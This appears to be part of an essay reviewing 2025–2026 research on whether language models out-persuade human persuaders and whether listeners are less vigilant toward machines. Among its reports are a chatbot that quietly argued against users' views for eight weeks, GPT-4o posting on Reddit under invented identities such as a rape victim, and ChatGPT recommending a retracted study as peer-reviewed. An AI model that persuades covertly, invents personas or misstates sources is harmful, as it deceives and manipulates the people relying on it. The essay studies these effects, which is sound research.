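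However, a citation helps only if someone follows it up. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended one study as the most directly relevant and described it as peer-reviewed, but did not mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. The paper exists, so a check for invented references would not have caught the problem. Human researchers had overlooked the retraction too, as 19 of the paper's 94 citations came after it.

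Checking sources helps less against an argument that uses true but selected facts. When GPT-4o had to use only accurate claims, 5.9% of its claims in favour of the conspiracy theories were still false. Someone who checked three of its claims at random would find no errors about five times in six. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A hearer can inspect every reason a one-sided argument gives, but not the ones it leaves out. To find those, she has to consult other sources or ask the model to argue the opposite side.

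## Machine persuaders compared with human persuaders

The argument about machines ends in a comparison with human persuaders, so the most direct test is to have people and language models try to change the minds of similar listeners and measure who moves them further. In the largest such test so far, the models were clearly more persuasive. Whether this was because listeners were less vigilant toward them depends on what the listeners knew about their partners and on what the human persuaders had to lose.

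### Champion debaters against language models

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The researchers published their plans before collecting data. In the first three experiments, listeners rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a 100-point scale. A program then randomly matched them with a human or machine persuader, who argued for the position by text chat, typically for six turns and 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a language model about a non-political topic. The machine persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to supply plenty of information, which had worked best in the earlier experiments with 19 models.

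The researchers tried hard to find people who could win:

- They started with 132 ordinary online workers.
- They ran a three-week knockout tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations, and invited the best 87.
- They recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions that everyone would argue for, had three weeks' notice, and did about eight hours of paid research.
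- They hired 19 professional canvassers at £140 an hour. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations in their career.

Except for the ordinary workers, who competed for £10 bonuses, the best persuaders in each group could win up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
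| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual did better than the AI either. The highest estimate for one person, a coached debater, was 9.9 points, about four points below the AI's average. The AI led on all ten issues. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of people. The AI's lead was only a little smaller among listeners who already knew more about the issue, falling from 7.0 points a quarter of the way up the knowledge scale to 5.4 points three-quarters of the way up.

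Coaching did not clearly make the debaters more persuasive. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener, and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more checkable claims, but they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be chance.

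In the original contest, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made one version of the AI wait about 92 seconds before each message and keep to about 55 words, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.7.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI is more persuasive than people because it gets more information into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%.

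The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, though. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made between four and five afterwards. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. The debaters seem to have persuaded people more per claim, but the experiment doesn't show why.

The slowdown also shortened messages, which left room for fewer facts, and lengthened pauses, which gave listeners time to think of objections. If speed helped the AI because listeners had no time to object, its lead comes partly from a failure of content vigilance. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility and have one piece of evidence against it. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, but the AI's effect didn't fade faster than the humans' did.

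Both effects faded, however. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the listeners again, and 2,782 of them rated the same positions, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

In the fourth experiment, listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity on the street and doorstep for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Neither had a detectable effect on giving from a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

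In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that gifts of pennies may be weak evidence about real donations. The firm's own figures support the objection. It had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, and deciding whether to give away £36 of your own money is different from deciding what to do with a bonus you received a few minutes ago.

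### Arguing for right and wrong answers

Nobody can mark a policy position true or false, so the policy contests don't show how well listeners told good claims from bad. But the researchers also fact-checked the persuaders' claims with software. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up. This is poor content vigilance, but it doesn't show that listeners were worse at spotting a machine's errors than a person's.

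In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. About 180 people worked alone. The others discussed each question with a partner, who was either one of 354 human persuaders or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The human persuaders earned money whenever the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. In a follow-up, the model DeepSeek v3 did the persuading, and Liu and colleagues compared it with the human persuaders from the first experiment on the kinds of question that both had covered.

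The quiz includes true and false claims from both people and machines, so it allows estimates of discrimination (d′) and the acceptance threshold (c). The last two columns below are calculated from the shares Liu and colleagues report.

| Partner | Followed when arguing for the right answer | Followed when arguing for the wrong answer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.31 | −0.55 |
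| Human persuaders | 85.1% | 35.4% | 1.42 | −0.33 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 91.9% | 34.7% | 1.79 | −0.50 |
| Human persuaders, same kinds of question | 89.8% | 28.2% | 1.84 | −0.35 |

Quiz takers told right answers from wrong ones about as well with a machine as with a person, but they were more willing to go along with the machine. Given how much the quiz takers varied, the difference between Claude and the human persuaders in d′, which measures the ability to tell right from wrong answers, could easily be chance. The difference in threshold, which measures willingness to go along, is several times larger than chance would usually produce. This is close to the hypothetical "possibility B" from the beginning, where people become less cautious but judge answers just as well.

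The conclusion that quiz takers told right answers from wrong ones about equally well with Claude and with human persuaders depends on the bell-curve model. Plain subtraction suggests they did worse with Claude, since the share who followed their partner was 43 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones with Claude, and 50 points higher with people. Liu and colleagues also report how often quiz takers answered correctly. When the partner argued for the right answer, this figure should equal the share who followed, but it is lower, at 82.4% for Claude and 78.0% for people. These figures give a d′ of about 1.06 for Claude and 1.09 for people, so the two are still nearly equal, and the threshold is still lower for Claude.

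Quiz takers agreed with Claude more often than with human persuaders, by 3.5 percentage points when the persuader argued for the right answer and by 10.3 points when it argued for a wrong one. At those rates, a quiz taker would do better with Claude than with a human persuader only if more than about 75% of the answers Claude argued for were right, and in the quiz about half were.

The lower threshold may simply reflect better messages. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote about 14, too few to make much of an argument, even though money was at stake. The threshold should not be attributed to the quiz takers' attitude to machines, because they were told that their partner could be another participant or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

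Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about a point per question over the ten questions. Nearly all of the loss came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer, while agreement with its right answers hardly changed. With human persuaders, agreement with right and wrong answers stayed the same throughout. So quiz takers got better at telling Claude's good advice from its bad advice, but didn't get better at this with people.

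Part of the reason may be that some quiz takers noticed the machine arguing for a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues looked at quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while their partner argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, and agreement with DeepSeek from 67.0% to 57.4%. Agreement with human partners went from 60.0% to 59.1%. People who resist once are probably stubborn in general, but that should have had a similar effect with human partners. Jones and colleagues found instead that people who got no feedback trusted a machine's next answer just as much after rejecting a false one. Their machine advisers talked for longer and chose harder questions for the final test, which may explain the difference.

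Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude's lead came partly from its tone. Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and people who heard more of these words agreed more often. The later contest with debaters doesn't support this explanation. The AI in that contest used fewer such words than the human persuaders, though it also hedged less, and adjusting for these differences didn't reduce its lead.

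### Why earlier comparisons disagreed

Until 2025, most attempts to compare people and machines came out roughly even. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, searched for experiments that compared them directly and found 112 candidates, of which seven met their standards. These had 17,422 participants and produced 12 comparisons. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the machines' favour, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. (The seven include an earlier version of the quiz experiment, so the two are not separate evidence.)

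An average near zero doesn't mean that the machines and people tied everywhere. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the studies, with chance responsible for the rest. The studies differed in almost everything:

- *The model.* It ranged from GPT-3, which could barely hold a conversation, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- *The format.* In seven comparisons participants read a single message, and in five they had a conversation.
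- *The topic.* Vaccination, propaganda, quiz questions and policy debates all appear.
- *The measure.* Some studies recorded what people did, others what they intended to do, and some only how persuasive the message seemed to them.

Hölbling and colleagues combined model, format and topic in one equation, which accounted for 82% of the differences. Conversations did better than single messages by about half a standard deviation. But the equation estimates six quantities from 12 data points, and they warn that it may fit noise. It also implies that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4 when the other factors are equal, which is hard to believe.

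The newer results are consistent with the idea that format matters. Nearly all the recent findings that machines are more persuasive come from live conversations, where a model can answer objections and keep adding facts. They also come from newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of these models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Advertisements can't respond to objections, so they are a weaker comparison than human debaters, but they are what campaigns use.

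### What the contests leave out

The human persuaders in the contests had no reputation to protect, because they were strangers whom listeners would never meet again and couldn't warn anybody about. Listeners didn't know that their partner was a world champion or had knocked on doors for a decade. The bonuses depended on how far the persuaders moved people, so they earned as much for a false claim that worked as for a true one.

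Neither side had a reputation in this design, so the machine's lead can't come from its lack of one. When the slowed AI and the coached debaters had nothing at stake and delivered similar messages at a similar speed, they were equally persuasive, which is about what the theory of vigilance predicts.

People can also shift their opinions more without being less vigilant. Someone who hears 37 claims for a policy has more reason to change her mind than someone who hears five, provided that the claims are mostly true and not too one-sided. Whether the AI's claims were mostly true depended on the model, as some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

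Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell listeners whether their partner was a person or a machine. They also didn't ask listeners afterwards which they thought it was, because many took part several times and the question could have affected their later conversations. Listeners rated how human their partner seemed, and the slowed AI scored 7.5 points higher than the fast one. Some people surely guessed that a partner who produced 300 well-organised words in a second was a machine, but a test of vigilance toward machines needs listeners who know they are talking to one.

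In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants discussed one of 60 UK policy positions with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Labelling the chatbot as an AI made little difference. Showing participants a card before the chat that disclosed the chatbot's intention and instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, by at least two points on each. The estimation method pulls the results for individual issues toward the average, which makes the consistency across all 60 less striking, but the direction is clear. People's defences do work against a machine when they are told what it is trying to do, which the AI label did not include.

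Listeners in the donation experiment could also rely on the charity's reputation, because Save the Children received the money whether a canvasser or an AI asked for it. A canvasser normally has to persuade people that the money will reach the cause. If the cause were unknown, perhaps an AI would do much worse, while a canvasser with a badge and a local accent would see a smaller drop.

People also get many of their opinions from people they know. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between friends can be unusually effective, and that a machine's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders the audience already trusts. No machine in these contests competed against a listener's relatives or doctor, who have the most to lose from misleading her in the model of repeated dealings.

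### Outside experiments

In the autumn of 2026, several writers looked for effects of machine persuasion and found little. If machines easily overcame people's vigilance, we might expect to see such effects by now.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reviews evidence from that year's US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, who lost badly. Polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas a late swing caused by AI messages should have favored Republicans. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign groups that used ChatGPT for covert propaganda. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

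This evidence is weaker than it looks. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and advertisements made with AI tools lack the conversation that made the machines persuasive in experiments. The first OpenAI report dates from 2024, when the models were much weaker. His most relevant fact is about campaigns that used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. In one campaign, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

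If every voter who replied moved 13 points, as much as listeners in the experiments did, the average change across everyone the campaign texted would be roughly 0.2 points. If that change faded as it did in the experiments, about 0.03 points would remain after ten months. Simon argues more generally that getting people's attention is now harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, against about $100 by traditional methods. That saving is proportionally much smaller than the saving from generating a message instead of writing it by hand.

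Ignoring the message is, in a sense, the first form of vigilance, since people who don't reply can't be misled. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, observe that most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes under "enforced exposure", which removes that defence. The 1.7% would be more informative next to the rate for texts from human volunteers. People ignore most texts from strangers, so without that comparison we can't tell whether they were avoiding a machine or a campaign.

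A chatbot that somebody consults every day, however, already has their attention. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this situation with 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group used the ordinary one and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the changes were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

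This is the closest thing to a field test of Maynard's worry about a familiar, helpful source with no visible motive, and people's views hardly changed. The quiet chatbot may have had few chances to persuade, though, since it argued only when the subject arose naturally, and most people don't often ask a chatbot about economic policy. The experiment shows that such persuasion is weak in the amounts people would ordinarily encounter, but not that people judged the arguments well. And in the open conversation, where they had every reason to be on their guard, their views changed a good deal.

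One covert test outside the laboratory did work. Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. By Linch's account, the machine's accounts did better than about 98% of real users. They posed variously as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Such identities are cues to competence and sincerity, and readers had no way to know they were invented. An anonymous person could have told the same lies, so the episode is stronger evidence that these cues work badly on an anonymous forum than that there is anything special about machines. The forum's members had also volunteered their attention.

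Linch places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and shaping what people pay attention to. He gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. That lack is weak evidence in one respect, because successful covert persuasion would be hard to see. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the AI Security Institute lists known cases, such as state-backed groups that used AI to invent job applicants and extremists who used it for recruitment, but acknowledges that these cases don't show how effective the influence was.

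### The missing experiment

No experiment has varied what the persuader has to lose. An experiment that could settle the matter would need human and machine persuaders, both with and without a record at stake, each arguing for some true claims and some false ones. Listeners would know which kind of persuader they had.

Giving a human persuader a record at stake is straightforward. She keeps one name through many conversations, listeners learn the next day which of her claims were false, later listeners see her score, and her pay depends on whether they choose to talk to her. A persuader without a record gets a new name for each conversation. Giving a machine a record at stake is harder because a bad score does not deter it. The score would have to affect somebody who can change what the machine says, such as an operator who loses money when it misleads people and can adjust its instructions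 overnight. Listeners would need to know about that arrangement, just as Air Canada's customers could see whose website they were on.

If the experimenters decide who argues for the false claims, as in the quiz, even a persuader with a reputation for honesty has to lie, so listeners can't use her reputation to judge her claims. If persuaders choose for themselves, those with a record will probably lie less, and listeners will then look better at judging them merely because they hear fewer falsehoods. The experiment therefore needs two stages. In the first, persuaders choose what to argue, which tests whether a record keeps them honest. In the second, new listeners read arguments from the first stage, half true and half false and similar in length, with randomly assigned descriptions of the source. Some descriptions would be false, so the researchers would have to tell participants afterwards.

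The results could come out in several ways:

- Listeners might judge claims better, or believe fewer of them, when they know that a human speaker has nothing to lose. If they make no such adjustment for a machine in the same position, human vigilance really is weaker toward machines, and for the reason the argument gives.
- They might ignore the stakes with people as well. A machine's missing reputation then takes away something that listeners weren't using.
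- They might judge machines worse whatever is at stake. The cause would then lie in how machines write, for example in fluency that is the same for true and false claims.
- They might treat all four kinds of speaker alike, and judge the arguments.

If listeners varied as much as the quiz takers did, and each judged ten claims, the experiment would need about 1,000 listeners for each kind of speaker, or roughly 4,000 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 in d′ between a record's effect on judgments of people and its effect on judgments of machines. That is feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more listeners than that.
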